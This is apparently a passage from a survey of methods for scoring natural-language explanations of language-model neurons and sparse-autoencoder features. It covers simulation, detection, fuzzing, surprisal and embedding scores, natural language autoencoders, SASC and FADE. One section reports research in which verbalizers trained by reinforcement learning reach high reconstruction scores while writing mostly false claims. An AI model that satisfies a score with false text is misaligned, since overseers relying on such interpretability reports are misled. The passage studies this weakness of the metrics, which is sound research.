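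A low average score could result from GPT-4's limitations or from the neurons themselves. GPT-4's limitations were partly responsible, since explanations written by people scored higher, stronger explainer models did better than weaker ones, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. As a check on the score, people compared explanations and tended to prefer those with higher scores. This check mattered because an explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations through some pattern in the wording that a person would not understand. Bills and colleagues also devised an ablation score, which replaces the subject model's real activations with the predicted ones, but it took a lot of compute and they relied mostly on the correlation.

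An experiment by Leo Gao suggested that the neurons themselves were also part of the problem. Even if a neuron mixes several concepts, another direction in the layer may correspond to just one. Gao started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and had GPT-4 predict its activations from the explanation. With those predictions held fixed, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is a smooth function of the direction, so Gao could calculate a small change in direction that would raise the score. Gao then repeated the cycle with a new explanation. In layer 10, the neurons had an average top-and-random score of 0.147, while the resulting directions averaged 0.718, which is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons in the original study.

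The result shows that the layer contains directions that a short explanation can describe far better than a typical neuron, but not that GPT-2 XL uses them. The procedure adjusts a direction to match its explanation, using the same score to guide the adjustment and to measure its success. A space with thousands of dimensions leaves a lot of room to adjust. SAEs avoid this circularity because they learn their directions by reconstructing the layer's activations, and explanations are scored only afterwards.

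### From GPT-4 to a specialised judge

Simulation scoring quickly became a standard test for SAE features. Bricken and colleagues used it in 2023, and Paulo and colleagues report that Anthropic later took a similar approach to the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Both Anthropic projects replaced the Pearson correlation with Spearman's, which compares the rank order of the activations and ignores their size. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this is a poor choice for rare features because the many inputs that neither activate the feature nor fit the explanation largely determine the result. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) applied the method to image models, using the image-and-text model SigLIP to evaluate explanations, and found that existing explanations of image neurons scored poorly.

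The original procedure requires the judge's probabilities for the numbers 0 to 10, which companies often don't release. Within months of the 2023 paper, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) had to use GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the judge because the public interface to GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities. Alternatively, the judge can write the numbers out. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which still uses simulation as one of four scores for SAE features, does this with Gemini Flash. The model is prompted to estimate how strongly the feature would activate on each of several pieces of text, and it returns a list of values such as 3.5 or 8.2. The prompt does not include the column of tokens and "unknown" marks that GPT-4 was given. Two papers that both report a simulation score may therefore have given their judges rather different tasks.

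In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce set out to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. A large model with a long prompt would have been too slow for scoring, so they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge. It reads a description and a passage and directly outputs an activation level from 0 to 10 at each token. They trained the first judge on descriptions chosen at random from those an explainer had written. They then used it to pick the best descriptions of a new set of neurons, and trained the final judge on those.

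The judge was used mainly to select descriptions. For every neuron, the explainer, a version of GPT-4o-mini, wrote 25 descriptions, and the highest-scoring one went into the database. Descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. In an example with five candidates, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and a description of word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The explainer had been trained on the highest-scoring descriptions, and after that, 50 attempts gave as good a result as 150 had before.

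Choi and colleagues compared the winning descriptions of 100 random neurons with descriptions written by a human expert. They chose the best description from each source on one set of passages and scored it on another.

| Judge | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons for which the automated description scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B model | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
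| Prompted 70B model | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The trained judge had learned from descriptions much like the automated ones, which might have biased it in their favour. With the prompted judge, which had no such training, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.02). The comparison was slightly uneven because the expert could see the judge's scores and revise but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the automated pipeline picked the best of 25. It is fair to conclude that the pipeline's descriptions score at least as well as a person's and take a small fraction of the effort.

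The increase from 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 does not measure progress, because the subject model, the passages, the explainer and the judge had all changed. Switching from the trained judge to the prompted one alone lowered the automated average by 0.23. The pattern across layers also differed, with scores falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising again.

Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 top passages and five random ones. This sample was weighted even more towards top passages than OpenAI's, and near misses were no easier to catch. This matters more when the scores are used to select descriptions. If two candidates explain the top passages equally well but one is too broad, the scores will seldom distinguish them, so the broad one has a good chance of entering the database. Choi and colleagues reported that, once people began to use the descriptions, precision proved important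 for tasks such as steering, where users need to know in which related contexts a neuron is inactive. They also warned that a trained judge can learn links between descriptions and activations that no person would make, and so give high scores to descriptions that people find less clear.

### Rebuilding the whole vector

Simulation tests an explanation of one neuron or feature on many tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead try to describe everything a layer holds at a single token. They use two language models, both adapted from the subject model. A verbalizer receives the activation vector, which is the layer's full list of activations at that token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. The score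 measures how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original.

The measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between the true and the rebuilt vector) / (average squared distance between the true and the average vector)

A reconstructor that always returned the average vector would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1. This scale differs from that of simulation scores. For a single neuron, the fraction of variance explained is at most the square of the correlation, so a simulation score of 0.7 corresponds to at most 0.49 of the variance explained.

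The score here is also the training signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each token, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the two models together, which raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstructor learned to copy the vector more accurately, and the verbalizer was trained with reinforcement learning to write text that improved the copies. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or even related to the vector's content. The initial summaries, and a penalty for drifting too far from their style, keep it in ordinary English.

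The texts can be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". The text for the line break, before the model had written anything, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, along with the words that went with it, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This changed the couplet's ending about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". But the texts also contain many false statements about the passage, so the researchers advise reading them for recurring themes and checking anything important by other means.

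Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the criterion itself. A reconstructor can rebuild a vector from a text that identifies it, even if the text doesn't correctly describe what the vector does. Their example is a text claiming that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction, in which case deleting the second, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how a model got from Dallas to the state's capital, Austin.

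Šekrst and Geld do not accept the couplet experiment as an answer to this, although changing the words changed what the model did. They reply that "mouse" simply points to a different region of activation space. Steering, not the reconstruction score, showed what that region does. They also discuss a test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from the texts. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, so the score depends at least partly on truth. But all of these claims were about the passage, not the model's reasoning, and the rate of false claims stayed flat during training.

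*How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides more direct evidence for the objection. It trained two autoencoders on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries Claude was told to make false. After training, their FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68, respectively, although 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were false or implausible as statements about the passage. Even in the normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

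A likely reason is that a small part of the text carries most of the information needed for reconstruction. Even when Claude made things up, it nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on each summary's final paragraph, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details plausible. However, its FVE was only 0.61, so across these systems a better reconstruction did not mean a more truthful text.

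Much of what the reconstructor uses may not be specific to the subject model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a finding by Anurin that the published autoencoders largely summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could use texts from another model's verbalizer, with a loss equivalent to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement training. Hong and Roth similarly found that one model's reasoning helped a reader predict a different model's answers.

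Simulation scoring is less exposed to this problem. GPT-4 was not trained together with the explainer, so it had to interpret the words in their usual sense, and a false description of when a neuron is active would lead it to wrong predictions on new passages. This protection weakens when the judge is trained on the explainer's own output, as Transluce's was. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for autoencoders, the score from the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer from the score from an independent one, and it judges each claim in a text separately. But Šekrst and Geld's objection also applies in part to simulation. A description can predict a neuron's activations by naming something that tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to, and may then fail on a different kind of text.

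## Detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding scores: the explanation as a classifier

Simulation scoring needs a predicted number for every token, which takes so much compute that researchers usually run it on only a few passages per feature. Paulo and colleagues gave the judge a simpler task so that they could test each explanation on many more passages. Four of their scores (detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding) treat an explanation as a binary classifier, which sorts text into passages that activate the feature and passages that do not. A fifth, the intervention score, tests the effect of changing a feature inside the model.

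### Why on or off might be enough

An SAE feature is zero on almost all text. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of the variation in its activation therefore comes from whether it is active at all. A predictor could do well by ignoring strength and predicting the feature's average non-zero activation wherever it expects the feature to be active, and zero elsewhere.

How much this loses depends on the spread of the non-zero activations. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, and its non-zero activations have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. A predictor that is always right about when the feature is active, but ignores strength, captures this share of the variance:

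share = (1 − p)m² / [(1 − p)m² + s²]

For a rare feature, p is close to zero and the share is about m² / (m² + s²). This is 80% if s is half of m, but 50% if they are equal. In the earlier example of five activations of 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2 among 100 tokens, it is 77%. So the argument holds for many features, but activation strength can still matter when a feature is rare.

Zhang and Wang tested whether scores detect errors about how strongly inputs activate a feature, which yes-or-no scores leave out. They built 80 artificial features and gave each a correct explanation and a false one. The false explanation was right about when the feature is active, but it swapped the inputs that activate the feature strongly with those that activate it moderately. Yes-or-no scores ranked the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of the 80 features, compared with 67 for a score based on predicted activation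 levels and all 80 for Zhang and Wang's own score, for which the judge ranks three passages by activation strength. Because the test uses false explanations built to contain this error, it doesn't measure how often real explanations contain it.

### Detection

In detection, the judge reads the explanation and five passages in random order. It answers 1 for each passage that it expects to activate the feature and 0 for each of the others, then moves on to the next five. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature in their main comparisons. The score is the judge's accuracy, which equals balanced accuracy when the two groups are the same size:

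detection score = ½ × (share of activating passages the judge accepts + share of non-activating passages the judge rejects)

The judge does not have to find the active token, so an explanation can score well by describing the right kind of passage even if it is wrong about the token.

Detection scores tend to be low when an explanation names a common kind of word but omits the context the feature depends on. One feature of Gemma 2 9B was active in phrases such as "this is technically correct syntax". The explainer described it as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. Many passages contain such verbs, so the description did little to help the judge identify the ones that activated the feature. The judge rejected passages that activated it and accepted others that did not, and the explanation's detection score was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

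### Fuzzing

Fuzzing adds marks around some of the tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. In a correctly marked passage, the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active. For the wrongly marked ones, EleutherAI first used other activating passages and put the marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens, matching the average number of marks in the correct examples. The score has the same form as before:

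fuzzing score = ½ × (share of correctly marked passages the judge accepts + share of wrongly marked passages the judge rejects)

The explanation about linking verbs scored 0.90 on this test. Because "is" was already marked, the judge only had to recognise it as a linking verb. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that an explanation identifies the right words but not the right context.

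The broad explanation "the word 'stop'" would also score well on fuzzing. A judge following it accepts a mark on "stop" in "don't stop" and rejects marks on other words. Fuzzing would show that the explanation is too broad only if a wrongly marked passage had its mark on "stop" in a phrase like "bus stop", and random marking seldom produces that.

Wrongly marked passages for fuzzing are difficult to make well. In EleutherAI's first tests, Llama 3 70B failed almost completely to recognise them, possibly because the task was too hard for it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found that the task can be too easy with the fuzzing items stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and their explanations, because the position of the marks can reveal the answer.

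Researchers still use both tests. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) follows EleutherAI's format closely, but compares fuzzing scores only with each other. This is sensible because the judge has to reject different things in detection and fuzzing, so a score of 0.8 on one may not mean the same as 0.8 on the other.

### Surprisal

Surprisal scoring does not ask the judge a question. It measures whether the explanation makes a passage easier to predict. The judge is a base model, meaning one that has only learned to continue text and has had no training in following instructions. Its prompt contains a description followed by sentences that fit it, several times over, and ends with the explanation and the test passage. Paulo and colleagues compute the probability of the passage x after the explanation, and again after the stock description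 "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the explanation's information value for that passage:

value(x) = log p(x | explanation) − log p(x | stock description)

The score is the AUROC of these values.

The subtraction matters because some passages are easy to predict whatever comes before them. Suppose the explanation raises the log-probability of a "don't stop" passage from −94 to −90, and lowers that of a cake recipe from −69 to −70. The recipe is still more probable, but the "don't stop" passage correctly ranks higher because its value is +4 and the recipe's is −1.

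This method has a weakness because it adds up changes in prediction over every token in the passage. An explanation that names a subject, such as banking, makes many words in a banking passage more likely. One that names a grammatical word might improve the prediction of a single token, and small changes across the other tokens can hide that gain. Paulo and colleagues think their current version of the score could be improved.

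### Embedding

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query and the passages as documents. The query is an instruction to retrieve sentences related to the explanation, followed by the explanation. Because texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, Paulo and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and each passage's embedding. The score is the AUROC of those similarities. They used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

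An embedding summarises a whole passage, so it can miss a feature that depends on one word. One Gemma feature was active on "plus" in sentences like "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs". Its explanation, about logical operators and conjunctions, had a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of 0.43. The sentence is about costs, so its embedding is not especially close to the explanation's.

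Paulo and Belrose had the same problem when they used embeddings to compare example passages directly, without an explanation. When they tried to separate passages by how strongly each activated a feature, most AUROCs were close to 0.5. They suggest this is probably because the surrounding text is similar at every activation strength, and an ordinary embedding model does not capture what the marks around the active token mean.

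### Random passages and near misses

Detection can test precision because it includes passages that the judge should reject, but how well it does so depends on the choice of those passages. For the "stop" feature, suppose that 60 of the 100 activating passages contain "don't stop" and 40 contain "won't stop", and that the judge applies each explanation without error. One test uses 100 random passages as negatives, none of which contains "stop". The other uses 100 passages that contain "stop" but do not activate the feature, such as ones about bus stops.

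| Explanation | Random negatives | Inactive "stop" passages as negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When every negative is a near miss, a judge using the broad explanation accepts all 200 passages and does no better than guessing. If a share h of the negatives contain "stop", the broad explanation scores 1 − h/2, so it beats the narrow one until near misses make up 40% of the negatives. Random sampling will almost never reach that share. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

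There are several ways to find harder negatives. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found that explanations tend to be too broad, so in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* they look for "close negative sentences", chosen by similarity. EleutherAI had tried using passages from related features, those whose SAE directions are close to that of the feature under test.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this second method changes the scores. They trained SAEs on eight language models and explained 100 randomly chosen features from each. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations, and Mistral Small judged up to 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones per feature. Average AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across the subject models. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.71 when the judge also read inactive passages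 on which a feature with a similar direction was active.

The harder negatives also nearly removed the difference between subject models. With random negatives, the features of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.833 and those of the much older GPT-2 scored 0.753. With harder negatives, the scores were 0.675 and 0.677. When the explainer and the judge swapped roles, the harder negatives shrank Gemma's lead from 0.063 to 0.003. So random negatives raise all the scores and can also affect which model seems to have the more interpretable features.

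A lower score on such a test does not always mean that the explanation is wrong, because two features may be so alike that no short description could separate them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled features and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" described 101 features across 18 layers. Detection could give that label a high score for every one of them, because it never compares a feature with its neighbours.

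McCann proposes a discrimination score to correct this. For each similar feature, the judge rates a passage that activates only the feature under test and a passage that activates only the other one. The score is the share of pairs in which the first passage gets the higher rating. A label that is equally true of both features gets about 0.5. McCann has not run the test with a judge, and unusually many features in the labelled set come from the same area of grammar. Features in different layers may also track the same thing, in which case a shared label is accurate. A shared label matters most to someone who wants to pick out one feature, for example to steer the model with it.

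### Strong and weak activations

The choice of activating passages also matters. Paulo and colleagues sort them by how strongly they activate the feature, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and draw ten passages from each, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. In the top-and-random samples of simulation scoring, by contrast, nearly all the activating passages are among those that activate the feature most strongly.

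Sampling by deciles shows where an explanation stops working. Explanations written from the strongest examples were the best at rejecting non-activating passages, but their accuracy on activating ones dropped quickly in the lower deciles. Explanations written from examples of all strengths lost less accuracy there. For example, one feature was active on words containing "buff". The explainer wrote only about buffers, things that separate or protect, when it was given the top examples. It added "buff" in the sense of an enthusiast and the television series *Buffy* when it was given examples of all strengths. The detection score was 0.74 for the first explanation and 0.93 for the second.

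The advantage does not hold for every feature. Another feature was most active in passages about food, often leftovers, and the explanation written from its top examples scored 0.89. The explanation written from examples of all strengths missed this pattern and vaguely described prepositions and articles, scoring 0.54. The two methods had similar median scores across features. Detection scores were 0.72 for explanations from top examples and 0.74 for those from all deciles, fuzzing scores were 0.73 and 0.77, and embedding scores were 0.70 and 0.68.

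These results arise partly because an explainer cannot describe activity it has never seen. As EleutherAI points out, explanations should also score higher when they are written from examples that resemble the test passages, so a test on all deciles favours explanations written from all deciles. Another reason is that weak activations tend to be less related to the feature's main pattern, especially in smaller SAEs. Someone who only needs to know what a feature's strongest activations mean could reasonably prefer the narrower explanation, even if it scores lower.

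### What the scores cost

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each. "All at once" is the shortcut from the 2023 method.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
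| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding needs about 4,000 input tokens per feature and no written answer, so it costs about $50 for 100,000 features. Prices change, but most of the difference in cost comes from the number of tokens. About 70% of the input for detection and fuzzing repeats from one prompt to the next, so a provider that stores repeated text could make them even cheaper.

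Researchers who use the leading closed models cannot get the probabilities that the shortcut needs, so they have to simulate token by token, which costs roughly 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Using Llama to score explanations of the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 would cost about $94,000 with detection and $3 million with token-by-token simulation. Embedding would cost about $8,000, and Paulo and colleagues suggest using it as a first pass to separate features with bad explanations from those with good ones.

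### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for the same 800 explanations of Gemma 2 9B features to see whether the four that take less compute measure the same thing as simulation. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
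| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree well because both depend on finding the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal, which both depend mostly on the passage as a whole, also agree well. Detection correlates fairly highly with both fuzzing and embedding, which is plausible because its judge reads for meaning but answers about the whole passage. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings.

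The same Llama model produced the simulation, fuzzing and detection scores, so some of their agreement could come from shared mistakes. A smaller comparison on 100 features suggests that this is not the main cause. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the simulation instead, the correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and the correlation between simulation and detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38.

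Even scores that usually agree can differ widely on a single feature. An explanation about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the judge only had to tell marked links from other marked text, but in simulation it had to predict which pieces of a long address would activate the feature. Another explanation, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating sentences mentioned movement, but the judge chose the wrong words in them. An explanation like this may be good enough to find relevant passages, but not to identify what the feature responds to in them.

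### Comparing neurons and SAEs

Paulo and colleagues used detection and fuzzing to compare SAE features with neurons. They counted only the 32 or 256 most active neurons at each token as active, because neuron activations are rarely exactly zero. The table gives median scores.

| What the explanations describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
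| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Explanations assigned to features at random scored 0.51, so the explanations of Llama's neurons did barely better than chance. Yet Choi and colleagues got an average simulation score of 0.61 for neurons in the instruction-tuned version of this model, when they kept the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron and tested mostly on the passages that activated it most. If a neuron responds strongly to one thing and weakly to many, its explanation can score well on that test and badly on one that weights all activation deciles equally. The near-chance result is therefore good evidence that a single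 sentence covers the whole range of a feature's activity better than a neuron's, but weaker evidence of how well a sentence describes a neuron's strongest activations.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, turned detection into a score for a whole SAE. GPT-4o-mini judges explanations of 1,000 features, and the SAE's score is the average. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail. For each feature, it collects windows of 21 tokens:

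- 12 windows around the highest activations
- 7 windows drawn from the remaining activations, with stronger ones more likely
- 10 windows drawn at random

The explainer receives ten windows from the first group and five from the second. The judge receives the remaining two from each group, mixed with the ten random ones, and predicts which of these 14 activate the feature. A window counts as activating if any token in it exceeds 1% of the feature's highest activation. The score is accuracy, the fraction of the 14 predictions that are correct.

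Plain accuracy makes these scores look better than those of Paulo and colleagues. The random windows seldom activate the feature, so a judge that always answered "no" would usually get 10 of 14 windows right, an accuracy of 0.71 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. An explanation that covers the two strongest windows but misses the two weaker ones still gets 0.86. The broad "stop" explanation would nearly always get 1.

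Most of the useful range therefore lies between 0.71 and 1, which may be one reason the score has trouble telling SAE designs apart. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier automated scores had the same difficulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench and advised against using two of its other metrics. The rest of the metrics in the audit were noisier and worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones than researchers had assumed.

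SAEBench's interpretability score generally rises as SAEs grow from 4,000 to 65,000 features, and Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma, but both comparisons used random negatives. If larger SAEs have more specific features, as Gao and colleagues expect, there are more non-activating texts that a scorer relying on their explanations could mistake for activating ones. Some of the apparent improvement could disappear with harder negatives, as Gemma's lead over GPT-2 did.

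## Scores based on text written or rated to match the explanation

Passages drawn from a corpus seldom include near misses, such as "bus stop" for a feature that is active only on "don't stop" and "won't stop". A language model can write near misses, so several scores start from the explanation instead of recorded activations. A writer model produces passages that fit the explanation, the subject model processes them, and the score depends on how active the neuron or feature is.

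Suppose a writer gets the broad explanation "the word 'stop'" and produces ten sentences about bus stops, stop signs and stopping for lunch, one of which happens to contain "don't stop". The feature is active on only that sentence. When the writer instead gets the narrow explanation "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", the feature is active on all ten sentences. The narrow explanation therefore scores much higher, although it scored lower than the broad one in detection with random negatives. But a writer following the narrow explanation is unlikely to write "won't stop", so the ten sentences cannot show that the explanation leaves out that case.

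### Measuring the response in standard deviations

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, introduced a test of this kind in the same month as OpenAI's neuron explanations. Their method, Summarize and Score (SASC), works on anything that turns a text into a single number, such as a neuron whose activations one averages over the text. SASC first runs the neuron on the three-word sequences in a corpus. GPT-3 reads 30 sequences picked at random from the 50 with the strongest response and writes five candidate explanations. For each candidate it then writes 20 sentences, half of them related to the explanation and half not. The score is

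score = (average response to related sentences − average response to unrelated sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's response over the corpus. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

To test whether this method finds correct explanations, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules with known answers. Each module responds more strongly to text whose embedding is closer to that of a set phrase, such as "related to math". SASC recovered the phrase 88% of the time, compared with 75% when GPT-3 summarised the top sequences without scoring, so the score helps to pick the right explanation. When the sequences came from a different, randomly chosen dataset, the figures fell to 67% and 54%. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even this harder test overstates the method's accuracy, because the replacement text came from the same collection of datasets. The artificial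 modules also respond to whole topics, which are probably easier to recover than a pattern like "don't stop".

Singh and colleagues also scored 31 explanations that people had written for features of BERT, an early language model. SASC's explanations averaged 1.6 standard deviations, and the human ones averaged 1.0. However, SASC used this same score to choose each of its explanations from five candidates, an advantage the human explanations didn't have.

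Standard deviations are a poor common scale for rare features. If a feature has an activation of 1 on a share p of texts and 0 on the rest, a perfect explanation scores

1 / √[p(1 − p)]

A perfect explanation would score about 10 for a feature active on 1% of texts and 100 for one active on 0.01%. The broad "stop" explanation, for which one sentence in ten activates the feature, would score 10 if the feature were active on 0.01% of texts. A perfect explanation of the more common feature would score no higher.

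Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to image models in *CoSy*, which compares a neuron's activations on images generated from the explanation with its activations on other images. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that such tests mostly check for higher activations, so they miss neurons that represent a concept with negative activations.

### An audit in both directions

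Sentences written to match an explanation can show that it covers too much, but finding what it leaves out requires searching real text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used both methods to audit 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with high simulation scores, and found a mean precision of 0.64 and a mean recall of 0.50. In this audit, an explanation means that the neuron is active on every string the explanation covers and on no others. For example, a neuron explained as "years between 2000 and 2003" should be active on "2001" but not on "pizza".

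GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences and judged which strings from the corpus the explanation covered. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. A small program therefore checked explanations about spelling instead.

The individual errors are more informative than the averages. The neuron explained as "days of the week" was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days on which it failed to activate had no "on" before them. The explanation included the most obvious words but left out the construction they appeared in. Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, for example "a minor turning point" with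 "a major turning point". The researchers read through 100 explanations with missed activations, and at least six had this problem with opposites. In most of the others, the neuron responded to something coherent but unrelated to the explanation, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

The concepts may be real but spread over several neurons. To test this, the researchers took groups of neurons with similar explanations and trained a linear classifier on their activations. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so most of that score came from having many neurons and a trained classifier.

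Reading an explanation strictly also requires someone to decide what it covers. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. The audit left out ambiguous sentences, but two writers could still produce different tests from the same explanation. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this ambiguity with a small formal language in which an explanation must specify an exact string, any form of a word, or a field of meaning such as colours. A test writer still has to judge what belongs to such a field. Explanations in this language performed about as well as ordinary English ones and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the English methods.

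### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

FADE computes four scores. Faithfulness concerns a feature's effect on the model's output, and the other three concern the text that activates the feature.

Clarity uses written text. GPT-4o-mini writes varied passages that express the explanation, and Puri and colleagues compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary sentences from a corpus. They avoided written negatives because a model told to keep off a subject may produce odd text. The score is

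clarity = |2 × AUROC − 1|

with the written passages as positives and the corpus sentences as negatives. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a neuron that signals its concept with negative activations can also score well. For the ten sentences written from "the word 'stop'", AUROC is about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, since ties count half, and clarity is 0.10. The narrow explanation gets 1.

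Responsiveness and purity use natural text. Puri and colleagues draw 500 sentences from the corpus, 50 from among those with the strongest activations and the rest from lower ranges. GPT-4o-mini rates each sentence 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if partly or vaguely present, and 2 if clearly present. The researchers discard the sentences rated 1. Responsiveness then applies the clarity formula, with the sentences rated 2 as positives and those rated 0 as negatives.

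Purity is the average precision of the same ratings:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

To compute purity, one ranks the sentences from strongest to weakest activation. Then pⱼ is the share of the first j sentences rated 2, and rⱼ is the share of all sentences rated 2 that are among the first j. Purity is low if the feature is strongly active on anything besides the concept. It treats the feature as a detector of the concept, whereas the audit of GPT-2 XL treated the explanation as the classifier, so low purity corresponds to low recall in that audit.

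The two scores can differ greatly on the same ratings. Suppose 20 sentences express the concept and 480 do not. The 20 strongest activations all come from sentences about an unrelated concept, and the 20 sentences about the first concept rank just below them. Each sentence with the concept still outranks 460 of the 480 others, so responsiveness is 0.92, but purity is only 0.32.

Puri and colleagues use four SAE features to show what different combinations of scores mean.

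| Feature and explanation | Scores | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the expression "under someone's belt"; explained as "belt" | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | Close to the right concept, but too unspecific to write from |
| Strongly active on "each", but also on many unrelated words | Reduced clarity and purity | The explanation covers only part of what the feature does |
| Active on several things, of which the explanation names the main one | Low purity | The feature is polysemantic |
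| Explained in terms that are much too general | Low responsiveness and purity | The explanation is too broad |

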